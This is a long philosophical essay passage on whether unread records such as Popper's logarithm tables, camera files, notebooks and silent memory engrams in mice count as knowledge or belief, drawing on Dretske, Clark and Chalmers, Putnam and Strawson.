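Popper's main example is a series of books of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books, but readers may find them too cumbersome to use. Years may pass before anyone opens one, and people may never look at many of the figures. He holds that each figure still contains objective knowledge. No person composed the figures, so they can't merely express what some author knew.

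Popper then supposes that humans have died out and that their successors, perhaps visitors from space, find and decipher the tables. They could do this even if no human had ever read the tables, so he concludes that a book needs neither a thinking author nor an actual reader, as long as somebody could decipher it.

Popper also gives the example of a nesting box in his garden. For some years the birds seemed not to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it carefully and began to build, but soon gave up. Popper says that whether a box is suitable for birds is an objective question, and that someone may take down a suitable box before any bird uses it.

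Popper's nesting box shows that a thing can be suitable for a use it never has, which few people would deny. It does little to settle whether unread figures are knowledge. A nest that no bird has lived in is still a nest, but it has never been a bird's home, and one would already have to know whether "knowledge" is a word like "nest" or like "home". Popper would not have minded this objection much, because he says it is "of no interest" whether he is entitled to call the unread figures knowledge. He cares more that they have contents one can study without studying anybody's mind.

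### The possibility of being understood

The argument about the tables can be set out as follows:

1. A text or table contains objective knowledge if somebody could, in principle, understand it.
2. Whether somebody could understand it does not depend on whether anybody ever does.
3. Somebody could understand the printed logarithms, even if nobody ever will.
4. Therefore, the printed logarithms contain objective knowledge even if nobody ever understands them.

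The second premise is safe. Being understandable is a disposition, like being fragile, and a glass can be fragile all its life without breaking.

The third is also safe, partly because logarithm tables are unusually easy to decipher, far easier than a diary in a lost language. To five decimal places, the logarithm of 2 is 0.30103 and the logarithm of 3 is 0.47712. Their sum, 0.77815, is the logarithm of 6. A visitor from space who had guessed what the digits meant could check the guess against thousands of sums like this one.

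The argument therefore depends on the first premise, that being understandable is enough. Popper admits that a book has to be "capable of being grasped" by somebody, but he accepts no further condition. His test is easier to pass than one based on what the *holder* of a record could do with it. The map on the sinking ship passes both tests, because its crew could have steered by it. The go-kart's log passes only Popper's test, since the go-kart's program can't read it but Popper would accept any reader, including an engineer or an extraterrestrial archaeologist.

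### What the library experiments show

Popper also offers two thought experiments. In both, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everything people have learned, including how to use them. In the first, libraries and people's capacity to learn from them survive, and civilization may get going again after much suffering. In the second, the catastrophe also destroys the libraries, and civilization will not re-emerge for many millennia.

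These thought experiments are effective against the view that books only express their authors' mental states or produce similar states in their readers. Suppose that forty years after the catastrophe, a survivor learns from an old manual how to build a steam engine. Nobody alive could have told her, and she did not work it out herself, so the instructions must have been in the manual even during the years when nobody opened it. Adams's argument about the fingerprints on the gun has the same form.

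However, the difference between the two outcomes comes entirely from books that people go on to read. If someone randomized the digits in a volume of logarithms that nobody ever opens, the recovery would take the same course. If the libraries survived but nobody could learn from them, the recovery would be as slow as if they had burned. Popper himself says that theories affect the physical world only through people who grasp them.

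One could still argue that the manual and the unopened volume were equally legible for the whole forty years, and differed only in that someone later opened one of them. But this repeats the argument about the two ships, which does not depend on the catastrophe.

The happier outcome also assumes a lot about the capacity to learn from books. In *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, the philosopher Susan Haack (2019) contrasts Popper with Michael Polanyi, who regarded scientific judgment as a skill that experienced scientists pass on to apprentices. For example, a doctor can see things in an X-ray that a layman cannot. If the catastrophe wiped out that skill, a well-preserved archive of X-rays would be of little use to the survivors.

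Polanyi concluded that nobody can make scientific knowledge fully explicit. Haack thinks this does not follow, because a cyclist may not know the mechanical principles that keep her upright, but someone else can write them down. Popper could likewise say that a sufficiently complete library would include a guide to reading X-rays. The survivors would still need practice, since, as Haack also points out, understanding the instructions for a piece of equipment is very different from having used it a few times.

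### Whether camera footage is like a logarithm table

Each entry in Popper's tables is a claim that a certain number has a certain logarithm, and it can be false. If the computer had printed 0.77851 for the logarithm of 6, that entry would conflict with the correct entries for 2 and 3, even if nobody ever added those two together. It is less clear that a video file contains any claims.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that scientists test theories against "basic statements", which are statements that a certain thing is at a certain place and time. Such a statement resembles a frame of video. "There was a visitor in a red coat on the porch at ten past four" is roughly a basic statement, and it contradicts the theory that nobody ever comes to the house in the afternoon.

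But Popper held that although an experience can motivate scientists to accept such a statement, only other statements can justify it. He compared the scientists' decision to a jury's verdict. On this comparison, the footage is more like an exhibit. It may persuade every juror that a visitor came, but the jury still has to state that in its verdict. Popper also held that objective knowledge becomes possible only with a language in which people can describe things and argue about them.

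The footage might still belong in Popper's third world for two reasons. First, the third world includes works of art, many of which contain no words. But this supports including a film more than security footage, because a director has thought about what the film should show. Second, the footage is not raw data, since Popper denied that pure data exist. He thought that even an eye has something like theories built into it, because it is prepared to react to some events and is blind to others. A camera is selective too. It records three color values at each point because human eyes have three kinds of color receptor, and somebody pointed it at the porch. But something can select without stating anything, as a sieve does.

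The footage does better than the tables in one respect, because the visitor it shows could have worn green or stayed at home. The logarithm of 6 could not have been anything else, so its entropy is zero and the table carries no mutual information about it, though the table does contain plenty of usable information for a clerk who can't calculate logarithms. Popper himself measured the content of a theory by how improbable it is, and by that measure a tautology, which is bound to be true, has no content.

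Suppose a program on the recording computer analyzes each frame and adds a line to a text file, such as "16:10, one adult, red coat". Popper's argument applies much more easily to this line than to the footage. The line can be false or contradict another line in the file, even if nobody opens the file. Yet by the data processing inequality, the line contains no information about the visitor that was not already in the footage. Objective knowledge therefore seems to depend less on how much information a record contains than on whether someone or something has expressed that information as a claim.

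### Scratched rocks and lost keys

Scratched rocks are a problem for the premise that something counts as knowledge if somebody could understand it. A glacier drags stones across the bedrock and leaves parallel scratches, from which a geologist can work out how the ice moved. If the premise is true, the bedrock contained knowledge about the glacier long before there were any geologists.

Popper could exclude the rock on the grounds that no human activity produced it. He compares the third world to a spider's web, a natural product of the animal that makes it, and people did at least build and program the computer that printed the logarithms. But he also says that a book does not need a thinking author, so if marks are knowledge because they are legible, it is hard to see why their origin should matter.

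A better reason to exclude the rock is that nobody *deciphers* the scratches. The geologist uses a theory about ice to infer from them that the ice moved south, and that statement is hers. The same reason counts against much of what one might want to find in the camera files. A visitor from space could use the image format to decipher a file into a grid of colored points. To infer from the grid that someone came to the door, he would have to know something about people and doors, as the geologist has to know about ice. If Popper's condition is loose enough to count the footage as knowledge that someone came, it seems to count the scratches as knowledge too.

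Whether an unreadable record qualifies depends largely on the meaning of "in principle". A file under ordinary encryption can still be understood in principle after the owner loses the key, because a reader with unlimited time could try every key. But a file encrypted with a one-time pad cannot be understood even in principle once the owner has destroyed the pad.

While the pad still existed, perhaps in another city, somebody could have fetched it and seen the picture. Burning the pad therefore removed the file's disposition to be understood, even though the file itself did not change. A key can likewise lose its power to open a door when somebody changes the lock. So examining a file is not always enough to tell whether it contains objective knowledge.

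### Every possible book

Persson (2012), in *Objective Knowledge*, a set of notes on Popper's book of that title, raises a different worry about legibility. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains a book for every possible combination of letters. Persson asks whether all knowledge already exists if a book contains knowledge merely because somebody could read it.

Suppose that one shelf of such a library holds 100,000 cards, one for each possible five-digit value of the logarithm of 6, from 0.00000 to 0.99999. Every card is legible, but only one is correct. Someone who doesn't know the logarithm would have to calculate it to find the correct card, and would then no longer need the cards. Popper's computer is useful because it prints only the correct value. So how a record got its content must matter, as well as whether anyone could understand it.

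Persson's question might not have troubled Popper. He says that the third world already contains many theories and arguments that nobody has produced or understood, and it includes false theories too. But on that view, the description of the visitor would belong to the third world even if the drive were empty, so showing that some content belongs there does little to show that a particular drive contains knowledge. This view is also hard to reconcile with Popper's comparison of scientists to masons working on a cathedral, because masons add stones that were not there before.

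### Haack's knowing subject

The best-known criticism of the lecture is that Popper's theory requires the people he leaves out of it. Haack (1979), in *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject*, starts from fallibilism, the view that we may always be mistaken, which Popper shared. She argues that fallibilism must be about people's liability to error, because a correct statement of the logarithm of 6 could not be false, but someone could still miscalculate it and believe the wrong answer. A theory of knowledge based on fallibilism therefore has to include people.

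Migotti (2018), in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*, describes a second argument from the same article, about how Popper separates science from pseudoscience. Popper sometimes uses a logical criterion, by which a theory is scientific if it is universal and some observable event could contradict it. At other times he uses a criterion of method, by which scientists should test their theories severely and reject those that fail instead of patching them up. Haack thinks Popper ultimately prefers the criterion of method, which only people can follow. Migotti credits Noa Latham with a more charitable reading, on which scientists should choose theories that observation could contradict so that they can test them. Migotti replies that the logical criterion then has no independent role.

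Haack also argues that the third world cannot be both a human creation and independent of human beings. Parusniková (2016), in *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3*, similarly argues that Popper failed to reconcile the independence of knowledge with the part that critical thinkers play in creating it. She adds that removing these thinkers from his theory undermined the critical activity that makes knowledge grow.

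The lecture gives a partial answer, that people often make things with consequences they did not choose. Popper agrees with Brouwer that the sequence of natural numbers is a human construction, but nobody decided which numbers would be prime. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is also about something people made, but nobody can make it true by wanting it to be. Popper claims only that the third world is *partly* autonomous. *Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978) kept this general picture a decade later, again describing separate "sub-universes" that interact.

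This is a good answer for mathematics. Once people have defined logarithms and chosen how to write numbers, every digit in the unread tables follows, whether or not a computer prints it. But the color of the visitor's coat does not follow from any human invention, so if the camera had been switched off, nobody could work it out later from the rules of the image format.

None of these objections shows that an unread table has no content. Haack herself distinguishes knowledge in the "state" sense, someone's knowing something, from knowledge in the "content" sense, what they know. This is close to Popper's distinction, except that her content sense still seems to involve somebody who knows the content. On that reading, if nobody has ever learned the fiftieth decimal place of some logarithm in Popper's tables, that digit is not yet knowledge in her content sense, although a reader could look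 it up.

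## Belief, access and memories that cannot be retrieved

Once a reader had looked up that digit, she would believe that it was, say, a 7, and she would know it. On the traditional account, which Popper rejected, all knowledge belongs to somebody, and nobody knows a thing without believing it. The recording computer's owner told the police the truth when she said she did not know who had come to the house, because she had no belief about it. If asked the color of the visitor's coat, she would have had to guess.

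The traditional account of knowledge requires belief, but it doesn't require that the belief be used. People know their own addresses while asleep, and they know many things they will never have occasion to mention. A defender of the account therefore has to explain how an unused belief differs from an unused file.

### Idle beliefs

Philosophers call a belief *occurrent* while somebody is thinking it and *standing* the rest of the time. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, give the example of Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. They say that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory, and that this belief does not disappear when she is asleep or drunk.

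Suppose Inga never hears about the exhibition and never thinks of the museum again. Her belief about its address then has no more effect on the world than the camera files do, but it is ready to have many effects. If someone asked her where the museum was, she would say 53rd Street. If she wanted to see a painting there, she would go to 53rd Street. If a friend told her he lived opposite the museum, she would conclude that he lived on 53rd Street too.

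A standing belief thus involves a set of dispositions. But the owner of the recording computer also has a disposition involving her files, since she would say the visitor wore a red coat if she opened the right one. Most people would say that the owner *found out* about the coat, whereas Inga only *remembered* the address. A theory of belief has to justify treating the two cases differently.

### What Dretske means by information

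Seven years before *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske tried to explain both knowledge and belief in terms of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarizes the argument. Dretske starts from Shannon's theory but objects that it is concerned with averages. If someone receives one message that a grandmother has had a stroke and another that a daughter is getting married, one can average the amount of information in the two messages but not their content.

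He therefore defines the information in a single signal. Let *r* be the signal, and let *k* be whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

This is far stricter than mutual information. A go-kart's log that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits about each turn, but no entry carries the information that the turn was to the left, because even when the entry is "left", the probability of a left turn is only 0.9.

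Dretske has three reasons for requiring certainty. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough, and a blurred picture made it 91% likely that the visitor wore red and 91% likely that she carried an umbrella. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be only about 83%, so the picture would carry each piece of information but not both together. Copying would also lose information. If each step were 91% reliable, a copy of a copy could fall below the threshold even though each step met it. Any threshold below certainty would also break the connection between information and knowledge. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, nobody can know that a ball drawn from it is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

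Dretske argues that every measurement treats some conditions as fixed, which is his reply to critics who may say that no real camera makes anything certain. We call a refrigerator empty although it contains air, and we trust a voltmeter without considering whether its spring has turned to putty. Someone reading the camera files may likewise ignore the possibility that a prankster projected a false visitor onto the lens. Dretske concedes that the choice of which possibilities to ignore is somewhat arbitrary or practical. But if scratches that look like people are a real possibility, a picture of a dark figure does not carry the information that somebody was in the yard.

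The picture of the visitor ordinarily carries the information that somebody in a red coat came to the door. For someone who knows that only one neighbor owns such a coat, it also carries the information that this neighbor came. The picture carries this information even if nobody looks at it. Dretske says that a magnetic disk can hold information that nobody knows how to extract, and that information existed before there were any minds.

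### From information to belief

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. To explain how information can cause anything, he imagines a friend who has arranged to knock three times, pause and knock three times more. If this pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, the information it carries causes your belief. The knocking may also frighten a fly, but any equally loud knocks would have done so too, so the information does not cause the fly's fright.

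A content-dependent effect, unlike other effects, would change if the stored content were different. Suppose the owner heard the drive spin and guessed that a woman in red was at the door. She might be right, but she would not know, because the drive would have made the same noise while saving any picture.

The recording computer has the information, and someone who looked at its files could come to know who came. To know this itself, the computer would need a belief, and it meets neither of the two conditions in Dretske's account of belief.

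A photograph of an apple and the statement "that is an apple" both carry the information that the thing is an apple, but the photograph also carries its size, its color and what lay next to it. Dretske calls the photograph's way *analog* and the statement's way *digital*. A belief has to code information digitally. He compares seeing to taking a photograph. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28, because she has not counted. To recognize something, a system has to pick out one piece of information and discard the rest. Dretske would not say that a computer recognizes anything if all it could do was pass along the information it received.

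The other part is the belief's role. A child learns what a bird is by seeing many birds and many things that are not birds, while someone corrects her. This creates a structure in her head that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same structure is active without that information, and she has a false belief. Beliefs also help determine what people do, along with desires and fears, and Dretske describes them as having "a hand on the steering wheel", an image he credits to the philosopher David Armstrong.

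The text file with the line "16:10, one adult, red coat" shows how one of the two parts can be present without the other. A program that writes this line does something like Dretske's digital coding, because it discards the visitor's height, her expression and the weather. But the line doesn't control anything the computer does, since nothing in the computer would happen differently if it said "green coat". The planning go-kart is closer to having a belief because it uses its estimate of the coming bend to steer, although an engineer may have designed it to do so, rather than the kart learning to.

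Dretske's definition allows for standing beliefs, because the structure only has to be able to determine a response. The definition is less clear about how easily the holder must be able to retrieve that structure. A belief that Inga can recall in a second and one that she could recall only under hypnosis might have the same cause and the same coding.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers make access central to belief. They compare Inga, who relies on her memory, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record what he learns and look it up when he needs it. When Otto hears about an exhibition at a museum, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she consulted her memory. The notebook does for him what memory does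 for her, and they see no reason why a belief has to be inside the skull. The philosopher Gertler calls this claim more contentious than their claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of someone's thinking.

If every stored sentence within reach were a belief, a person would believe everything in her local library. Clark and Chalmers therefore describe four features that make Otto's a clear case of belief. The owner's camera drive has few of these features.

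| Feature | Otto's notebook | The owner's camera drive |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts on relevant matters without consulting it | Yes | No |
| The information is directly available without difficulty | Yes | No, she has to go to the computer and search the footage |
| The person automatically trusts what she or he finds | Yes | Probably |
| The person consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is there for that reason | Yes | No, the camera saved it before anyone had looked |

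Clark and Chalmers anticipate the owner's answer to the police. They say a file counts less clearly as part of what someone believes if she often answers relevant questions with "I don't know" without checking it.

An owner with different habits could meet every condition except prior acceptance. She might wear glasses that display the relevant frame whenever someone asks about a visitor, and never answer without looking at it. Clark and Chalmers regard prior acceptance as debatable, because people may acquire beliefs from things they never consciously noticed. But without that condition, she would believe that a woman in red had come to the door from the moment the camera saved the picture, even if she was asleep upstairs and expected nobody. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to keep the condition, or something like it, for records that are made automatically.

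The main objection to the original case is that Otto has no belief about where the museum is until he reads the address in his notebook. Before that, he believes only that the notebook contains the address. This would explain his walk just as well, since he wants to see the exhibition, looks up the address, and then forms a belief about where the museum is.

Clark and Chalmers reply that one could describe Inga in the same way: she wants to go to the museum, believes that her memory contains the address, consults it, and then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody explains her behavior like this, because she relies on her memory constantly and mentioning it adds nothing. Otto relies on his notebook just as constantly. They also imagine a twin who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inward, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to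 51st Street, so the content of the entry affects his behavior, as the content of a mistaken memory would.

The reply is fairly strong for Otto, but it does not apply to the owner. If she goes to the computer after the police leave, the longer explanation is correct. She believes the camera may have recorded the visitor, which explains why she opens the file before she says anything about a coat.

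Even memories inside the head can be more or less accessible. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say Lucy believes the address as long as she can retrieve it, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results or needed a psychotherapist's help. They do not discuss memories that a person could not retrieve by any effort of her own, though neuroscientists may have produced such memories in mice.

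### Memories that only light can reach

When someone loses a memory, either the brain has lost its record of it or the record is still there but the brain cannot retrieve it. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early discussion of amnesia whose author thought the two explanations equally reasonable and saw no way to decide between them. Ordinary memory tests cannot distinguish them, because an animal would fail in either case.

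Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT found a way to test directly for the record. The researchers mark the brain cells that are active while a mouse learns something, and later switch those cells on with light. They call the lasting changes that learning leaves in the brain an *engram*.

Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, used mice whose recently active cells could make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocked the marking until a day before training, so that the protein would mark cells active at about that time. The cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a region that is important for memory. The experiment then went as follows:

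1. Each mouse spent five minutes in a box with a grid floor, red light and a smell of vinegar, where it received three electric shocks.
2. Immediately afterwards, the researchers injected it with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, or with salt water.
3. A day later, they put it back in the box. The mice that had received salt water froze, as frightened mice do. The mice that had received anisomycin froze much less.
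4. On the second, fifth or eighth day after training, they put it in a box that looked and smelled different, and switched a blue light in its brain off and on in three-minute periods.
5. The next day, they returned it to the first box.

In the unfamiliar box, neither group froze while the light was off, and both froze while it was on. The test included 10 mice given salt water and 12 given anisomycin on the second day, 9 and 10 on the fifth, and 9 and 8 on the eighth. When the anisomycin mice went back to the box where they had received the shocks, they again showed little fear. Roy and colleagues call an engram *silent* if light can activate it but natural cues cannot.

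### Whether the light only frightens the mice

To check whether the light could make mice freeze without reviving a memory, Roy and colleagues shone it into the same animals before training, when they had no marked cells. The mice did not freeze. The researchers also found that the two groups had similar numbers of marked cells, so the drug had not interfered with the marking.

The laboratory's first experiments, published in 2015, included further controls. Some mice explored the training box without receiving a shock, and shining light on the cells marked there did not make them freeze. In other mice, the researchers suppressed activity in another part of the hippocampus during training, so that the memory did not form properly. Shining light on the marked cells later did not make these mice freeze either.

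Another of the 2015 experiments tested whether a silent engram was about a particular place. Mice explored a box without being shocked, and some then received anisomycin. Later, the researchers shocked the mice in a different setting while the light activated the marked cells. The mice afterwards froze in the box they had explored but not in a third one, and those given anisomycin froze as much as the others. The marked cells must therefore have carried information about that particular box, because a general alarm signal would not have made the mice fear one box and not the other.

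The 2017 experiments also suggest where the record is. Brain cells that had been active together during training kept their connections to one another under anisomycin, but the drug prevented the usual increase in dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where a cell receives signals. When Roy and colleagues used a toxin to block the connections from the marked cells to the next part of the hippocampus, light no longer made the mice freeze, with or without anisomycin. Blocking the connections into the marked cells did not affect recall by light. They conclude that the memory is stored in which cells connect to which, and that stronger connections help natural cues retrieve it. Consistent with this, weak light produced freezing in the group given salt water (9 mice) but not in the group given anisomycin (8 mice), while stronger light produced it in both.

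In their most telling experiment, Roy and colleagues did not use light. They injected anisomycin into only one area of the hippocampus in some mice, and made the marked cells there produce extra amounts of a protein that helps spines grow. One day after training, these mice did no better than untreated ones. By the fifth day, their spines were back to normal density and they froze more when they returned to the training box, although nobody had shocked them again. What they later remembered about the box must already have been in their brains when they behaved as if they had forgotten it, much as the instructions in Popper's library must have been in the manual before a survivor opened it.

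### How far the finding goes

Silent engrams can also have causes other than a drug. According to the review *Optogenetics*, Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016) used light to recover lost memories in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease. They also strengthened the connections to the marked cells, which restored the density of the spines and the animals' long-term memory. In *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025) report rescuing memory in another Alzheimer's model, using an engineered receptor that responds to a drug instead of light. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, lists an experiment by Guskjolen and colleagues in which light brought back memories that adult mice had formed in infancy and forgotten.

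Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) reported an important limit in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*. They gave mice salt water, anisomycin, or anisomycin together with cycloheximide, which stops protein production at a different step from anisomycin. They then shone light on the endings of marked cells that connect the hippocampus to the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

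| Injection after training | Mice | Fear in the training box | Freezing when the light was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 9 | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin | 8 | Impaired | Yes |
| Anisomycin and cycloheximide | 7 | More strongly impaired | No significant freezing |

Kim and colleagues suggest that anisomycin alone stops the connections between marked cells from growing larger but lets new ones form, while the combination prevents both. Their group had earlier found that blocking protein production for six hours prevented both, and that light then failed to bring back the memory. The new study did not examine the connections directly, and seven mice is a small sample. Even so, the results count against a general claim that memories survive without new proteins, because both drug treatments produced amnesia but light could bring the memory back only after anisomycin alone.

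Other researchers accept that the record survives anisomycin but disagree about why natural cues cannot reach it. The commentary *Rehebbilitating Memory* proposes that the animal learns in an internal state created by the drug and cannot remember outside that state. The evidence is that a second dose just before the test can bring the memory back. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* adds that a reminder before the test, such as the shock or the original surroundings, can also restore the memory. In these cases the memory returns even though the drug prevented the usual strengthening of connections, so the lack of stronger connections cannot fully explain the forgetting.

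*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, warns that stimulating engram cells with light also changes the activity of unmarked cells nearby, so activating the engram may not account for all of an animal's improvement. This is a reasonable caution about using light as a treatment. It casts less doubt on the basic finding, because the light would also have disturbed neighboring cells in the mice whose cells were marked in a box without shocks, and those mice did not freeze.

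### Whether the mouse knows

A mouse with a silent engram walks around inside a box where it was shocked the day before. One could say that it knows the box is dangerous but cannot show it, that it has forgotten, or that it holds a record it cannot retrieve. One can say it has forgotten even if the record survives, because people also say they have forgotten names that come back to them an hour later.

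The mouse arguably knows, because learning left a lasting trace of the shock in its brain, and that trace can still control its behavior. The mouse's inability to explain itself doesn't count against this, since Dretske wanted his theory to allow animals to know things without giving reasons. Light also seems only to activate the trace that is already there.

But the light makes the mouse freeze in a harmless box. Someone who knew that the first box was dangerous would be wary in the first box, where the mouse shows little fear. The memory controls what the mouse does under the light, but only when the researchers switch on the laser. Clark and Chalmers require information to be available when the subject needs it. On their account, and on any account that treats belief as a guide to action, a mouse whose engram is completely silent no longer knows that the first box is dangerous, even though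 it still has the record.

The silence is not always complete. The mice given anisomycin froze less in the training box than the others, but some of the marked cells still responded there more often than chance would predict. There may be no sharp point at which a weakening memory stops being knowledge, just as there is none in Lucy's case.

The disagreement about why natural cues fail also matters here. If a second dose of anisomycin is enough to bring the memory back, only the mouse's circumstances have to change, and the mouse seems to have kept a standing belief that it can reach only in a certain state. If new spines have to grow, the mouse's construction has to change. Under the rule that one may change a system's circumstances but not its construction, the memory would count as knowledge in the undrugged mouse on the first explanation but not on the second. Counting it as knowledge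 on the first explanation is rather generous, since a mouse in the wild would never receive a second dose.

Ordinary speech fits this fairly well. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* notes that some patients with functional amnesia, whose brain scans are usually normal, recover lost memories, and takes this as a sign that silent engrams were probably present. If such a patient suddenly recalled her sister's name after months of being unable to, her family would say that she had remembered it, not that she had learned it again, but they would hardly say that she had known it all along.

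### Records in a brain and records on a drive

Suppose that Otto learned the museum's address before he fell ill. In *Where is the engram?*, a short account of the 2015 experiments, Ryan thinks that memories patients with Alzheimer's have lost may still be present in their brains. If Otto's memory of the address is still present, he has two records of it, an engram that he cannot retrieve and a notebook entry that he consults whenever he needs it. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the notebook entry is a belief and the engram is not, so being in the brain is not enough to make a record a belief.

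The go-kart's log is also a record that its holder cannot access, but making it usable would take more than activating it, which was enough for the silent engram. The researchers activated the mouse's cells without having to know how they encode the box, and the rest of the brain responded as it would to any memory of danger. Sending current through the kart's storage drive would not improve its steering. An engineer would have to write a program to interpret the log, because nothing in the kart was ever able to.

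A deleted file is a closer match to the engram. On many hard drives, deleting a file removes only the entry that records where the file is, and the data stay until something overwrites them. If the owner deleted the picture of her visitor this way, the viewer would no longer find it, but it could display the picture again if a recovery program restored the entry. If she had overwritten the data, restoring the entry would not bring the picture back. She would see the same empty folder in both cases, just as an observer of Kim and colleagues' mice would see amnesia after either drug treatment.

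*What is memory?* (Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa, 2016) defines the storage of information as collecting and cataloging data "so that they can be retrieved on request". A laser can retrieve the silent engram but the training box cannot, and a recovery program can retrieve the deleted picture but the viewer cannot. Whether either record is still stored under this definition therefore depends on which requests count.

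## Minds that never influence behaviour

According to most theories of belief, a belief guides what its owner does under at least some conditions. If every mental state had to have outward effects, or at least be disposed to have them, a sealed recording could never be anything like a thought. Hilary Putnam and Galen Strawson each imagined creatures that seem to think and feel without meeting that requirement.

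### Pain that nobody shows

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Putnam argued against logical behaviorism, which philosophers in Vienna developed around 1930. Logicians had defined each number as a set (two, for example, as the set of all pairs), so that statements about numbers became statements about sets. Behaviorists hoped to translate statements about pain in the same way, into statements about what people in pain do or would do. Putnam says that nobody ever carried out such a translation. He says they retreated instead to the weaker claim that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some connection with behavior, for instance that people in pain normally wince or say "ouch".

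Putnam compares pain to a disease. Doctors first knew polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word "polio" had therefore meant something like "whatever normally causes these symptoms", and a cause is not made up of its effects. If pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing, it could occur in creatures that never wince.

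Putnam's adult "super-spartans" feel pain but, for ideological reasons, have trained themselves to suppress every scream, flinch and bead of sweat. They sometimes admit to being in agony, but in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry, which is enough to connect the species' pain with behaviour. Putnam then supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the ideology. If a single adult gave up the ideology and began to groan, he could report that his pains were no worse than before. The behaviourist would then have to accept that the whole species feels pain, but also that it would have been improper to say so if this one man had never lived.

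In a more extreme version, the inhabitants of the "X-world" do not even report pain, and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that nothing follows from the bare fact that someone is in pain about how they will behave, or even how they will probably behave.

A behaviorist could object that nobody could tell the X-worlders from people who really feel no pain. Putnam answers that one could examine their brains. Suppose scientists detect a new kind of wave coming from human brains, and find a simple scheme for decoding it into sentences that match what people are thinking. If the same scheme turns the waves from an X-worlder's brain into complaints about pain, chance is not a plausible explanation. Putnam allows that further evidence could overturn the conclusion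 that they feel pain. For example, the X-worlders might also emit a different kind of wave, which decodes into boasts about how they have fooled the scientists.

### Whether the pain is only held back

The behaviorist has a good reply to at least part of this. A glass in a box of foam is still fragile, although it will not break if someone drops the box. An X-worlder who has to make an effort not to scream likewise seems to be disposed to scream but held back by something else. The Royal Institute of Philosophy counts Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein as the two most influential philosophical behaviorists, though both usually refused the label. Ryle explained much of the mind in terms of dispositions, and a follower of his can accept Putnam's story and still say that pain is a disposition that other things can block.

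The X-worlder in pain does not scream because he believes that screaming is shameful and does not want to disgrace his family. A full account of what someone in pain would do therefore has to mention beliefs and desires. This is a difficulty for the behaviourist, who had hoped to explain those in terms of behaviour too.

Functionalists accept this. As Protevi (2016) summarizes in notes for a philosophy course, they define a mental state by its causal relations to a system's inputs, outputs and other states. Pain might be whatever detects damage, starts avoidance and calls for help. Putnam had already sketched a theory of this kind in a note to *Brains and Behavior*, where he says that the same functional organization can produce almost any behavior, depending on the circumstances. A super-spartan's pain still makes him want it to stop and competes with his pride, so a functionalist can recognize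 it as pain. Putnam's examples are effective against the behaviorism he describes but cause little trouble for functionalism.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's Weather Watchers are harder to accommodate, because they aren't suppressing any behaviour. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes a description of them as intelligent beings "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather". They can feel, think, want and believe things, but they have no limbs or voices, and no disposition to act. A Watcher might hope for sun all morning, notice a gap in the clouds and feel let down when it starts to rain.

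The story is mainly an objection to the action-based theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held. The encyclopedia gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. On this theory, her desire is just a disposition to get herself some tea, and her tendencies to feel good about tea and to keep thinking about it are side effects. A Watcher that hopes for sun has only the side effects, so the theory implies that it has no desire.

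Strawson rejects the reply that a Watcher *would* act if it had a body and knew how to clear the clouds. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) explains his reason, which is that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, if Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, a pile of the same chemicals as his body would be too, since it would applaud if someone arranged it into a person like him. This is close to the rule that one may change a system's circumstances but not its construction, which kept the go-kart's log from counting as knowledge for the kart.

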